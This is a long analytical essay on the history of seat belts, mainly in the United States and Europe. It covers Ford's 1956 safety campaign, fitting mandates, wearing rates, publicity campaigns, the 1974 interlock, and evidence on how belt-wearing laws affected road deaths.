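The sales figures don't support that conclusion. Ford's factory sales of cars fell by 25.5 per cent in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6 per cent. Its share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6 to 28.4 per cent. In a survey at the Chicago Automobile Show, 31 per cent of people who wanted to buy a Ford gave safety as their main reason. Some Ford officials believed that the campaign had sold about 200,000 extra cars. Ronan argues from this evidence that safety did sell.

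He overstates his case. Ford's market share would also have stayed steady if the campaign had no effect either way, and nobody has explained how the officials arrived at 200,000. Ford's share rose further in 1957, to 30.4 per cent, after the company had gone back to advertising styling and performance. McNamara's own survey of people who bought a 1956 Ford found that a respectable minority, 14 per cent, had chosen it mainly for safety.

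Orders for belts are better evidence, because they show what people paid for. Ford announced that one buyer in seven had ordered them, while Ronan cites another count of 11.2 per cent. In their first years on sale, power steering had attracted 4 per cent of Ford buyers, tinted glass 6 per cent and automatic transmission 25 per cent. The comparison somewhat overstates demand for belts, since power steering and automatic transmissions cost far more. But Ford also ran out of belts, so some people who wanted them may have gone without. McNamara told Congress that the buckle makers were used to supplying about 50 a month and that Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 a day.

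Other evidence from the period suggests much weaker demand for belts. Nash found after a year that only 1,000 of the belts in its 40,000 cars had been used, and George Romney, who later ran the company that absorbed Nash, testified that customers had wanted them taken out. University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) describes customers removing belts "in droves", and reports that even the Ad Council, which makes public service advertisements, worried that a belt campaign would be unpopular. These accounts are compatible with Ford's orders, because Ford sold belts to the minority of buyers who wanted them, while Nash supplied them to everyone.

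Ronan estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of people who bought a 1956 car, across the industry, bought belts. Ford Division probably accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of those buyers. General Motors, Ford's largest competitor, had said it would not provide belts. In response to Ford's campaign, it was offering them as an option by late autumn 1955, and for a few months competition spread belts without any law.

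Chevrolet pulled ahead of Ford in sales from late December 1955, and in late January 1956 Ford's management ordered its publicists to play safety down. By late summer Ford's advertisements did not mention it. Ronan also repeats a story that General Motors executives had pressed their former colleagues at Ford to stop promoting safety. The story comes mainly from Ralph Nader, a safety campaigner and fierce critic of General Motors. It may be true, but falling behind Chevrolet was enough reason for Ford to stop.

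Ronan blames the retreat for a ten-year delay that he says caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths. Ford had estimated that belts in all vehicles would save 20,000 lives a year, and Ronan multiplied this by ten. For his total to be right, every car on the road, including old ones, would have needed belts from 1956, and nearly everybody would have had to wear them. Even if Ford had persisted, belts would have saved only a small fraction of that number.

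### Why the other makers held back

A belt cost a maker about $5. Ford hoped to sell 1.5 million cars, so putting five belts in each would have cost $37.5 million, far more than its entire advertising budget. Belts for only the two outer front seats would have cost $15 million. That was a lot to spend when Ford was unsure whether its customers would use the belts, and a waived licence fee would not have reduced the cost.

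Belts were cheap for a buyer who ordered them with the car. Ford charged $25 for belts and padding together and $16 for padding alone, and the difference matches the $9 price that the museum gives for belts in *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*. Adding a pair of Ford belts later cost about $30 with installation, and a mechanic needed two hours or more to drill through the floor and bolt them down. In the 1956 Chevrolet and Buick, the belt also had to pass sharp metal edges at the base of the seat that could cut it. An American who became interested in belts after buying a car therefore faced a much higher price, so the makers' choice of standard equipment greatly affected how many cars had them.

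Makers also competed on power and styling. Average horsepower climbed steeply in the early 1950s, and Chevrolet's slogan for 1956 was "the hot one's even hotter". Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had barely changed its own, so one cynical explanation of Ford's safety campaign is that McNamara had little else to advertise.

According to one critic, General Motors also feared reminding customers about crashes, and felt that anything that made driving look like "anything but fun" hurt business. This fear probably influenced the company, but it can't explain why America and Sweden differed, because Vattenfall's suppliers had given the same reason for refusing belts.

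A better explanation is that the market leader supported belts in Sweden and opposed them in America. Volvo, the Swedish leader, made belts standard, and its president was personally committed to them. The American leader sold half of all new cars, and the challenger that promoted belts backed down within five months. Volvo brought the three-point belt to America in 1963, and Bohlin toured the country with Bertil Aldman, then head of Sweden's belt-testing authority. By Volvo's account, they found the industry negative and the public sceptical. Volvo had only about 0.3 per cent of the American market in 1965, too little to put pressure on Detroit.

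### How much the laws did

American makers could fairly reply that they had finished fitting front lap belts by 1965, before Congress passed any safety act. All new cars also had outer rear lap belts by model year 1967, which went on sale a few months before the government proposed the federal rule. On this view, the market was slowly getting belts into cars, and the mandate only confirmed what makers were already doing.

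The state laws weaken this reply. A company that sells cars nationwide would rather not build a separate version for Wisconsin, so a law in some states can change the cars sold in all of them. Still, the makers did more than the laws required, since some states required only anchorages and about half had no such law in 1964. Pressure from doctors and safety groups, or the prospect of more laws, could explain why they did more.

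We can't tell from the yearly fitting figures whether makers started fitting belts more widely before Wisconsin acted or only afterwards. Kahane puts front lap belts in 20 per cent of new cars in 1960, then 35, 50, 65 and 80 per cent in the next four years. The rise is exactly 15 points every year, so it must be a line drawn between a few known or assumed values, and it would look the same in either case.

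A more useful comparison is between belts that a law required and belts that no law required. Kahane mentions no state law that required a shoulder belt, and in 1967, when almost all new cars had lap belts, fewer than one in a hundred had three-point belts. The three-point belt was newer and more expensive than the lap belt, so front and rear seats make a better comparison. In model year 1974 every new car had three-point belts in front, as the rule required, but only 0.6 per cent had them at the outer rear seats, where a lap belt was enough. The same manufacturers fitted both and already knew how to build the belt. By 1987 the rear figure was still below 10 per cent. It then rose to 31 per cent in 1988, 68 per cent in 1989 and 100 per cent in 1990, around a federal requirement that took effect in December 1989. A better belt is worth less in the back because people sit there less often,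 but this was equally true in 1974 and 1990, so it does not explain the rise.

The rear-seat figures also show that fitting a device before the deadline isn't necessarily voluntary. Makers redesign cars on their own schedule and often prepare for a rule they can see coming. They began to install three-point belts in pickup trucks and vans between 1972 and 1974, before a requirement took effect in January 1976. They may have expected that rule too, or they may have found it convenient to use a belt they now had to buy for their cars.

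Europe gives less support to the idea that laws had to come first. Britain required front belts in new cars from 1967 and made owners add them to newer existing cars from 1968, according to *Seat Belts: History*, a factsheet from the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents. (The factsheet also dates a requirement for all cars built in Europe to 1965, which the Swedish and German dates contradict.) Germany had no requirement until January 1974, although Volkswagen had by then been selling Americans cars with three-point belts for about six years. Sweden, where belts had spread fastest, passed its fitting requirement after Britain and the United States. By then the law could do little to spread belts in general. Its main effect was to make manufacturers that still used the diagonal belt switch to the three-point one.

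## Belt use before it was compulsory

Almost all American cars had belts by the late 1970s, but only about 14 per cent of people in the front seats wore them (Bigelow, 1979, *Review of Programs Designed to Encourage Use of Safety Belts*). Requiring belts in cars was not enough to get most people to wear them. Before any state passed a wearing law, American officials and researchers tried publicity, buzzers and a device that stopped the engine from starting until belts were fastened, but most of these did little to increase belt use.

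### How many people wore belts

About one in five American drivers wore a seat belt in 1976, and the rate then fell. *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Safety Belt and Child Restraint Usage Programs* (Nichols, 1982), a review for NHTSA, reports that 13.5 per cent of drivers nationally wore belts in 1978, 10.9 per cent in 1979 and 11.9 per cent in 1981. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) puts the rate at 14 per cent in 1984, the last year before laws requiring belt use began to have an effect. If 11 per cent of people wore them, three-point belts in every car would prevent only about 5 per cent of deaths.

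Drivers wore shoulder straps less often than lap belts. Observers who looked into cars of model years 1968 to 1971 found 9 to 16 per cent of drivers wearing only the lap belt and 1 to 6 per cent wearing both belts. This fits NHTSA's finding that at most a quarter of lap-belt wearers also fastened the separate shoulder strap.

Americans who chose to buy seat belts seem to have worn them more than later owners whose cars came with them. In 1963, when only 9 per cent of cars had belts, 47 per cent of people with belts always wore them on local trips and 74 per cent on longer ones, according to *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-solve Vehicle Occupant Safety*. These figures probably come from what owners told interviewers, and people exaggerate. In a 1977 survey for General Motors, drivers' answers implied an average wearing rate of 31 per cent, more than twice what observers counted a year later.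 But even half of the 1963 figure for local trips would be well above the wearing rate around 1980. When belts became standard equipment, they also reached the many buyers who would never have ordered them, so it's not surprising that the average owner used them less.

Belt use was higher in Sweden, but not by as much as the country's early lead in fitting belts would suggest. In Volvos, the front-seat wearing rate rose from little more than a quarter in the mid-1960s to about 40 per cent in 1971 and 1972. Bohlin reported a rate of about 70 per cent in 1973 models shortly before Sweden's belt-wearing law of January 1975. Drivers of other cars wore belts much less often. Swedish surveys on all kinds of roads found 15 per cent wearing belts in 1971 and 36 per cent in 1974. In the back seats of Volvos, which the law did not cover, only about 6 per cent of people wore belts in 1975.

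Other European countries had similar rates of belt use before their laws made it compulsory. The table compares counts from ECMT's *Resolution No. 38 Concerning Seat Belts* (1978), a report by Europe's transport ministers, with the single average Nichols gives for each country. All figures are percentages.

| Country | Year of ECMT count | In towns | Outside towns | Nichols's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
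| Denmark | 1975 | 13 | 34 | 25 |
| Finland | Early 1975 | 8 | 31 | 40 |
| Netherlands | 1974 | 13 | 28 | 26 |
| Norway | 1973 | 13 | 35 | 36 |
| West Germany | 1975 | 22 | 34 | 34 |

Nichols, who was arguing for a voluntary programme in the United States, gives averages that look too high. For Finland, Norway and West Germany, they equal or exceed the rate on country roads, where people were much more likely to wear belts. A fairer summary is that about a third of Europeans wore belts on the open road and perhaps one in eight in town.

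Americans were therefore unusually reluctant to wear belts, but no country in these surveys, including Sweden, got most of its motorists to wear them without a law. Motorists in the new Volvos were the one large exception.

### Publicity

Television advertising had no measurable effect in the best experiment on it. In *A controlled study of the effect of television messages*, Robertson, Kelley and colleagues (1974) used a cable television system designed for marketing studies, with two separate cables. For nine months they showed several well-made belt messages to the homes on one cable, on average more than 100 times a month, and none to the homes on the other. Observers then recorded whether drivers from the two sets of homes were wearing belts, and found no significant difference.

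The design is strong because both groups of drivers lived in the same place. Other influences on their habits, such as a bad local crash or new car models, would have affected both groups. The experiment can't rule out a gain of a percentage point or two, and results from one community may not hold for a whole country. Still, few road safety campaigns could afford to show people a message three times a day for nine months, as this one did.

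A slightly earlier American campaign shows why the second cable mattered. For *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety* (1972), Fleischer supplied belt announcements to selected radio and television stations in 1971 and measured the results with 22,000 observations of vehicles and 2,000 telephone interviews. Salinas, California, got frequent announcements for five weeks, Modesto got fewer, and Bakersfield got only the usual amount of safety advertising. In slow traffic in Salinas, the wearing rate rose from 10 to 14 per cent, but this is weak evidence that the announcements worked, because the rate in Bakersfield rose from 9 to 11 per cent during the campaign and reached 16 per cent three weeks afterwards. The rate did not rise in Modesto or in fast traffic in Salinas. Fleischer concluded that the announcements had little effect on belt use or on attitudes.

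The main evidence on the other side comes from Britain, where 12 per cent of motorists wore belts in 1971. The government then paid for television advertisements in which a popular presenter interviewed crash victims in hospital. They ended with the slogan "Clunk-Click Every Trip". The campaign ran for about six weeks a year, cost a little over £1 million each time and reached 80 to 90 per cent of the public. Belt use rose to 26 per cent after the first year and 28 per cent after the second.

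The British campaign had no comparison group, and belts were spreading through the country's cars at the same time, because new cars now had to have them. But drivers don't replace old cars fast enough for this to double the wearing rate in a year, so the advertisements probably had some effect. Perhaps a national campaign gets people talking about belts in a way that messages to half the homes on a cable system can't. Even so, the British rate levelled off at about a third, and the government had to pay for the campaign every year to keep it there. Across Europe, ECMT found that recommending belts, even with intensive publicity, usually got no more than 20 to 30 per cent of people to wear them, and that the rate generally dropped fairly steeply when the campaign ended.

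Swedish officials put more effort into personal contact and rewards. They asked companies to have employees who wore belts encourage their colleagues to do the same, and recruited schoolchildren to remind motorists. In one campaign they handed bingo cards to people they saw wearing belts, and drew the winners of cars and television sets on air. The Swedish rate rose from 15 to 36 per cent during these campaigns, but Volvo was also changing its belts at the time, so we can't attribute the whole rise to the campaigns.

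*Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use* (Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues, 2022) reports a more favourable result for persuasion, from a randomised trial of 218 young American adults who did not always buckle up. After six weeks of automated text messages, 41 per cent said they always wore a belt, compared with 20 per cent of the control group. However, the researchers did not observe anyone driving, and people who had received the messages knew which answer the researchers wanted. In an earlier programme in Virginia schools, the share of children who said they wore belts most or all of the time rose by 15 percentage points, while observers recorded a rise of only about 4.

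Employers had more success than broadcasters. Companies such as DuPont and Dow Chemical, and some US Air Force bases, required belts for people driving on the job or on their property, and reported wearing rates of 60 to 90 per cent. Nichols warns that many of these figures are not backed by good observational surveys. If they are even roughly right, a requirement could get Americans to wear belts without being a law, as long as it came from somebody they had to obey.

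### Retractors, buzzers and the interlock

Early belts were a nuisance because the wearer had to adjust the length by hand, and a belt adjusted for one driver would not fit the next. A retractor solves this by winding the belt onto a spring-loaded reel that lets the wearer lean forward but locks in a crash. Volvo introduced it on some of its more expensive models in the late 1960s and made it standard in 1973. Seat belt reminder lights became common in Volvos at about the same time.

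Bohlin tried to separate the effects of the retractor and the reminder using Volvo's accident files. He found that the retractor raised belt use by 25 per cent and the reminder by 64 per cent, and was surprised that the reminder did more. He must have meant relative increases, since adding 25 and 64 percentage points to Volvo's earlier rate of 40 per cent would give more than 100 per cent. On that reading, the two together would double belt use, from about 34 to 70 per cent.

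These effects are large, but they come from an unusual group. Volvo's customers had picked a make known for its belts, and the first to get retractors had also paid for an expensive model. Bohlin was comparing owners of different cars while the Swedish government was campaigning hard for belts. Convenience likely helped, but his figures are probably an upper limit on what the same equipment would do for ordinary drivers.

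American experience with reminders was much less encouraging. From January 1972, NHTSA required a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Drivers soon learned to silence the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it. According to the Transportation Research Board, one study of private cars found no significant effect. But in a study of rental cars, drivers wore belts on 23 per cent of trips in cars without a reminder and on about 50 per cent in cars with one. The results differed partly because people are less likely to tamper with a car they have to give back. A third of the rental drivers said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

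NHTSA next turned to the interlock, in 1974 models, as a stopgap until automatic protection was ready. Its electronics checked that each front-seat occupant sat down before fastening the belt, so leaving a belt permanently buckled no longer defeated the system.

The figures come from three sets of observations and give the percentage of drivers wearing any belt. Robertson counted belt use at 138 sites in six urban areas, and NHTSA counted it in 19 cities. A few years later, NHTSA surveyed the same model years again, as the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported.

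| Model year | System | Robertson | NHTSA, 19 cities | NHTSA, later survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | None | 23 | – | – |
| 1972 | Buzzer and light | 25 | – | – |
| 1973 | Buzzer and light | 28 | 28 | – |
| 1974 | Interlock | 59 | 67 | 29 |
| 1975 | Interlock at first, then a brief reminder | – | – | 24 |
| 1976 | Brief reminder | – | – | 21 |

The interlock more than doubled the wearing rate within a year, which no advertising campaign had done. The better three-point belt became compulsory in the same models, but it does not explain the increase. Drivers of the 1976 models had the same kind of belt without the interlock and wore it much less.

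The public hated the interlock because it would not let people start the car, even to move it along a driveway or let it idle, unless they buckled up first. Many owners disconnected it. After many complaints, Congress abolished the requirement in October 1974, little more than a year after it began. Congress also barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock again, or a buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. The eight-second reminder that replaced the interlock made little difference in a test with rental cars at Phoenix airport, where 13.1 per cent of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts with the reminder and 12.8 per cent without any.

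Little of the gain lasted. In the later NHTSA survey, belt use was only 8 percentage points higher among drivers of 1974 models than among drivers of 1976 models. Robertson's *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock* found an even smaller difference, with about two-thirds of drivers unbelted in 1976 models and similar results in 1974 and 1975 models. During the year of forced buckling, people mostly learned how to disable the device instead of forming a habit of wearing belts.

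The interlock is evidence that more than a mandate was needed. The interlock mandate worked while it was in place, but voters got rid of it. NHTSA had imposed it with hardly any trials, on a public that mostly did not wear belts and had never lived under a law requiring it. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over policies that would force them to buckle up, whether through an interlock or a law with fines.

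### Why people left belts undone

People interviewed about why they did not wear belts usually cited inconvenience, discomfort, laziness, forgetfulness or fear of being trapped in a burning or sinking car. In the 1977 survey for General Motors, over a third of respondents feared being trapped, and only 12 per cent of them wore belts regularly, compared with 27 per cent of those without this fear. But people may also adopt such a fear to justify already not wearing a belt, and Nichols writes that most specialists suspected the stated reasons were partly excuses.

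*Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, by the American psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, offered an explanation for not wearing belts that does not depend on mistaken beliefs about them. Americans made about 163 billion person-trips a year by car and light truck. Using this figure and accident statistics, the psychologists estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Someone who drives to the shops without a belt will almost certainly come home unhurt. Each safe trip rewards the decision not to buckle up, because buckling up would have taken a little effort and brought no visible benefit.

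The odds look different over a lifetime. The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years. If each trip carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one fatal accident is

1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1 per cent. The same sum for disabling injuries gives about 33 per cent. A road safety official sees the total for everybody. One death per 3.5 million trips, over 163 billion trips, comes to about 47,000 deaths a year. Slovic and his colleagues thought this was why officials and motorists exasperated each other, since each side had some reason to think its own view correct.

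They also thought that not wearing a belt was partly rational. That is too generous if the belt's only drawback is the time it takes. Suppose fastening and unfastening it takes five seconds, or about 56 hours over 40,000 trips. A belt that prevents 45 per cent of deaths lowers the lifetime risk of dying in a crash by about half a percentage point. If an early death takes away 35 years of life, the average gain is more than 60 days, before counting injuries. For non-use to be sensible, the belt would have to be quite unpleasant throughout the trip, as some early belts may have been.

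People treat other rare dangers in the same way. In a farm management game that the psychologists ran, players could insure against several hazards. Each policy cost $500 and each hazard had an expected loss of $495, but some hazards were more likely than others. Of the players, 73 per cent insured against a one in four chance of losing $1,980, but only 33 per cent insured against a one in 500 chance of losing $247,500, enough to make them lose the farm. Outside the laboratory, Americans were slow to buy flood insurance even when the government paid 90 per cent of the premium.

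The single-trip explanation fits the surveys fairly well. The risk on any one journey is tiny in every country, and wearing rates were low wherever there was no wearing law. People wore belts more on open roads, where a crash seemed more likely or more deadly. But the explanation doesn't show why Swedes in new Volvos were five times as likely to wear belts as Americans were a few years later. Convenience, reminders and the kind of person who buys a Volvo must account for most of that difference.

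If people ignore belts because they think about one trip at a time, telling them about the lifetime risk might persuade them to wear belts. Slovic and his colleagues tested this on 79 people, mostly students, who had answered an advertisement in a University of Oregon newspaper. They told one group the odds for a single trip and the other the odds for 40,000 trips. In the single-trip group, 10 per cent (4 of 41 people) expected the information to change their belt use, while 39 per cent of the lifetime group expected to wear belts more. Compulsory protection, by belts or air bags, was supported by 54 per cent of the single-trip group and 78 per cent of the lifetime group.

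This experiment is weak evidence. The researchers gave each group an argument along with the odds, telling the single-trip group that wearing belts was "just not necessary" and the lifetime group that it was "quite important". The difference between the groups could be due to these arguments rather than the odds. The participants also only predicted what they would do, minutes after reading the material, and the researchers warned that a run of safe trips might gradually erase the effect.

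Waller, Li and colleagues later measured behaviour in *Evaluation of the Effect of Perception of Risk Messages* (1983). They tested messages that Slovic's firm had developed, one of which said that one driver in three would have a serious accident over a lifetime of trips. They recruited people around Chapel Hill, North Carolina, for what they called a health study, and obtained usable records for 234 of them. Each person came to three meetings and, between the second and third, phoned in up to 15 times to hear the message again. Two control groups heard a message about exercise and the heart instead. A parking attendant secretly noted who was wearing a belt.

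The researchers found no overall effect. Among people who had arrived unbelted at the first meeting, 7 of the 18 who got the lifetime message (39 per cent) were wearing belts when they arrived at the third, compared with 12 of the 49 in the control groups (24 per cent). With so few people, the gap could easily be chance, but the study could also easily have missed a real gain of that size. A local campaign was also offering rewards for wearing belts at the time. The message may have helped a little, but most of those who had started out unbelted were still unbelted after 15 repetitions.

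Slovic and his colleagues had already written that if motorists could not keep the lifetime risk in mind, strictly enforced belt-use laws or automatic devices such as air bags might be the only way to protect most of them.

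## What wearing laws changed

Wearing laws got far more people to wear seat belts than publicity or buzzers had, but only when people expected a penalty. The evidence comes mostly from natural experiments, in which researchers compare the same place before and after a law, or places with and without one. Governments don't choose at random when to pass laws, so other changes can distort the comparison.

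The Australian state of Victoria made belts compulsory in 1970, and the rest of Australia followed by 1973. ECMT cites a study in which Australian road deaths fell by 27 per cent and injuries by 20 per cent over five years. By 2009, annual road deaths in Victoria were less than a third of the 1970 figure. Belts can't explain all of that drop, because they would prevent less than half of car occupants' deaths even if everyone wore one. A simple comparison of deaths before and after a law can also include the effects of better roads, safer cars and other road safety campaigns.

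### The law and the fine

West Germany made wearing a seat belt compulsory in 1976 but introduced no penalty for eight years. By ECMT's counts, the wearing rate rose in 1976 from 22 to 32 per cent in towns and from 34 to 47 per cent outside them. The rates had already risen by 9 and 5 percentage points respectively between November 1974 and the 1975 count, so the law itself may have added only a few points. According to DPMA, the rate was still around 60 per cent when the government introduced a fine of 40 marks on 1 August 1984, and it then rose to over 90 per cent. DPMA doesn't explain who counted or how, but a change of method is unlikely to account for a 30-point rise.

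Countries that did not prosecute people generally had smaller increases. The table gives ECMT's wearing rates in towns and outside them, in per cent.

| Country | Before the law | After the law | Did the authorities prosecute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 13 and 34 (1975) | 83 and 89 (1976) | Apparently yes |
| Netherlands | 13 and 28 (1974) | 54 and 70 (1975) | Apparently yes |
| Finland | 8 and 31 (early 1975) | 38 and 66 (1976) | Only people who ignored a warning |
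| Norway | 13 and 35 (1973) | 27 and 59 (1976) | No |
| West Germany | 22 and 34 (1975) | 32 and 47 (1976) | No |

The belt-wearing rate in Finnish towns reached 54 per cent at the end of 1975, then fell within a year. Belt wearing was fairly high on Norway's country roads without prosecutions, so a legal duty alone has some effect. France fined 108,036 people under its belt law in 1975 and 136,657 in 1976, and in those years at least three-quarters of people wore belts outside towns.

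Switzerland made belts compulsory in January 1976, but police checks slackened in 1977 and the country's highest court annulled the rule that September. An eye clinic in Bern treated 15 people for eye and face injuries from car accidents in 1975, 6 in 1976 and 20 in the first nine months of 1977. About 77 per cent of Swiss drivers still wore belts in 1977, so much of the rebound was probably chance, and the law may not explain the earlier dip. In 1980, 52 per cent of Swiss voters approved a new law.

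### Two kinds of American law

American states passed laws with two kinds of enforcement. Under primary enforcement, police can stop a car because someone in it is unbelted. Under secondary enforcement, they can fine an unbelted person only if they stopped the car for another reason, such as speeding.

*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Cohen and Einav allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes in a given year. A secondary law raised the wearing rate by about 11 percentage points and a primary law by about 22. In states that switched from secondary to primary enforcement, the rate rose by about another 13 points after the switch.

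The size of the fine, which ranged from nothing in Rhode Island to $100 in Virginia, made no measurable difference. American drivers seem to have cared more about the chance of being stopped.

Individual states varied widely around the averages. The wearing rate rose from 16 to 52 per cent in New York and from 33 to 73 per cent in Hawaii, both with primary enforcement. With secondary enforcement, it rose only from 24 to 27 per cent in Idaho and stayed at 40 per cent in South Dakota. Massachusetts, Nebraska, North Dakota and Oregon each passed a law, repealed it and brought it back within about two years. Their wearing rates dropped sharply after the repeal and rose again when the law returned. This is good evidence that the laws themselves changed behaviour, and that requiring people to wear belts for a year or two did not create a lasting habit.

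Nationally, the share of drivers wearing belts rose from 14 per cent in 1984 to 42 per cent in 1987, as laws took effect in 29 states, including the ten most populous, according to Kahane. By 1995 every state except New Hampshire had a belt law. Belt use kept rising, to 86 per cent of front-seat occupants in 2012 and about 90 per cent in 2017. Part of the later growth came from stricter laws, as the number of states with primary enforcement rose from 9 in 1993 to 33 in 2012. National campaigns such as "Click It or Ticket" also publicised police checks.

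New Hampshire still has no wearing law for adults. In 1998 its wearing rate was 56 per cent, higher than in Massachusetts (51 per cent) or North Dakota (40 per cent), which both had secondary laws. By 2017 it was 68 per cent, far below the national rate that year but nearly five times the national rate in 1984. After three decades of laws and campaigns elsewhere, most people in New Hampshire wore seat belts without being legally required to, though some may have learned the habit in other states or as children.

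### How many deaths a law should prevent

Let *e* be the share of deaths that a belt prevents among its wearers, and let the wearing rate rise from *u*₁ to *u*₂. If nobody wore a belt, *N* people would die. With a wearing rate of *u*, *N*(1 − *eu*) die. The law should therefore reduce deaths by the fraction

*e*(*u*₂ − *u*₁)/(1 − *eu*₁).

If *e* is 0.45, as NHTSA estimates, the American rise in belt use from 14 to 42 per cent should have cut deaths by 0.126/0.937, or about 13 per cent. The German rise from 60 to 90 per cent after the fine should have cut them by about 18 per cent.

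This formula assumes that everyone has the same risk of a fatal crash and that people drive the same way once belted. It also covers only the seats the law applies to. ECMT printed a Dutch version that allowed for back seats by assuming that 80 per cent of the dead had sat in front. With belts preventing 60 per cent of deaths and the average wearing rate rising from 15 to 45 per cent, this version gave a 16 per cent fall in deaths. ECMT concluded that 1,196 people would have died in Dutch cars in 1975, instead of 1,005, if belt use had not increased. The 191 lives saved are a prediction, because nobody observed what would have happened without the law.

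### What happened to deaths

Car deaths in Sweden fell less than expected after it made belts compulsory in front seats on 1 January 1975. Sweden fined about 18,000 people that year, yet 620 car occupants died, only 3 per cent fewer than the average of 640 over the previous five years. The preliminary count for 1976 was 564, which Bohlin expected to rise. If the law raised the national wearing rate from 36 to 80 per cent, and four-fifths of the dead had sat in front, deaths should have fallen by about 18 per cent, to around 525.

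Bohlin argued that a belt law could achieve less in Sweden than in other countries because few car occupants died there, many people already wore belts, and most of the belts were good three-point ones. Only the high wearing rate helps to explain the small fall, and the estimate of 18 per cent already allows for it. A low death rate doesn't change the percentage of lives that a law should save, and good belts should increase it. Bohlin also mentioned changes in the number of cars and the distance people drove, which is a more promising explanation because traffic may have been recovering from the oil crisis of 1973–74. Poor fit could also have mattered, since ECMT cites Swedish investigations in which badly worn belts gave only 30 to 50 per cent of their effect.

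In Volvos, the law appeared to work almost exactly as predicted. Bohlin compared 2,969 accidents before the law with 2,026 after it, as the wearing rate rose from about 50 to over 90 per cent. The share of drivers with serious injuries fell from 2.34 to 1.29 per cent, a reduction of 45 per cent. If belts prevented 68 per cent of serious injuries, as he estimated, the formula gives a reduction of 41 per cent. For front passengers he found a reduction of 67 per cent, more than belts could have achieved even if every passenger had worn one, so luck must have played a part. Bohlin also measured injuries per accident, so his figures can't show whether belted drivers started having more accidents. Norin, Carlsson and Korner (1984) called the law's effects "very positive" in *Seat Belt Usage in Sweden and Its Injury Reducing Effect*, but they too relied partly on Volvo's studies.

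Britain's law began on 31 January 1983, at first for a three-year trial, and the sudden start made its effect easier to see. *Road Casualties in Great Britain During the First Year with Seat-Belt Legislation* used monthly figures from January 1979, allowed for trends, seasons and traffic, and found clear reductions among drivers and front passengers. James Durbin and Andrew Harvey, statisticians at the London School of Economics, found 23 per cent fewer car drivers killed or seriously injured, according to Commercial Motor's *Trial Goes Full Circle*. The simple formula predicts a fall of about 30 per cent if belts prevent 45 per cent of such casualties and the law raised the wearing rate from a third to 90 per cent, the level Germany reached with its fine. The law therefore reduced casualties, though perhaps by somewhat less than the formula predicts.

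In 1979 the transport secretary, William Rodgers, said that making people wear seat belts could save up to 1,000 lives a year. In October 1985 the Department of Transport put the saving at 200. *The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Use in Great Britain* nevertheless reports that deaths fell by as much as expected, which suggests that its forecast was much lower than Rodgers's.

The best American estimates also show a smaller benefit than the formula's. By the formula, if a primary law raises the wearing rate by 22 points from 31 per cent, the average before the laws, deaths in front seats should fall by 11 or 12 per cent. In Cohen and Einav's data, deaths per mile among people in vehicles fell by about 4 per cent after a secondary law and 6 per cent after a primary one. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*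 and found a reduction of 5 to 9 per cent for primary laws. For secondary laws the result depended on the method, and the reduction almost vanished when they compared only with states that never passed such a law.

NHTSA found no such gap abroad. In 1984 it compared the rise in belt use with the fall in deaths in 11 countries and Canadian provinces that had passed laws. On average, the falls implied that belts cut wearers' risk of death by 47 per cent, close to NHTSA's estimate from crash data. But a disappointing result such as Sweden's can be lost in an average over 11 places.

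A common explanation for the shortfall is that the riskiest drivers are the last to start wearing belts. Suppose a fifth of drivers are reckless and three times as likely as the rest to have a potentially fatal crash. If the wearing rate rises from 14 to 42 per cent entirely among the careful drivers, deaths fall by about 9 per cent instead of 13. Later increases of the same size should then prevent more deaths, because they include the reckless drivers. Cohen and Einav looked for this pattern and did not find it.

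Their result doesn't settle the matter. They estimated that raising the national wearing rate from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government expected 5,536. They attributed the difference to NHTSA's use of wearing rates for drivers in fatal crashes, whereas their own rates came from observers who stood at junctions in daylight, usually in midweek. The two measures would differ if people in fatal crashes wore belts less often than ordinary daytime drivers, as one would expect if the riskiest drivers are the last to start wearing them.

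### Do belted drivers take more risks?

The other explanation is risk compensation. A driver who feels safer may go faster or follow more closely, which cancels part of the belt's benefit and endangers people outside the car. In a go-kart experiment, people who started unbelted drove faster after putting a belt on, but those who started belted did not slow down after taking it off.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975, when he concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023). He thought that drivers have a demand for risk, so if a rule makes crashes less harmful to them, they drive more dangerously, and extra deaths among pedestrians and others offset the lives saved in cars. He was more cautious in his booklet *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), where he called the evidence broadly consistent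 with some increase in risk-taking.

Peltzman studied a group of federal equipment mandates from the 1960s rather than wearing laws, as Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* explains. The mandates covered belts, padded instrument panels, stronger windscreens, better brakes and energy-absorbing steering columns. Most Americans did not fasten their belts in those years, so his data offer little evidence about the effects of laws that require people to do so.

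His method also drew criticism. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that Peltzman had used trends in published death figures and economic variables, whereas several researchers had found that belts and the federal standards substantially reduced occupants' deaths in crashes. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found that the rules had reduced deaths, with little or no offsetting behaviour. But Garbacz's later papers found that belt use either made no difference or was associated with more deaths.

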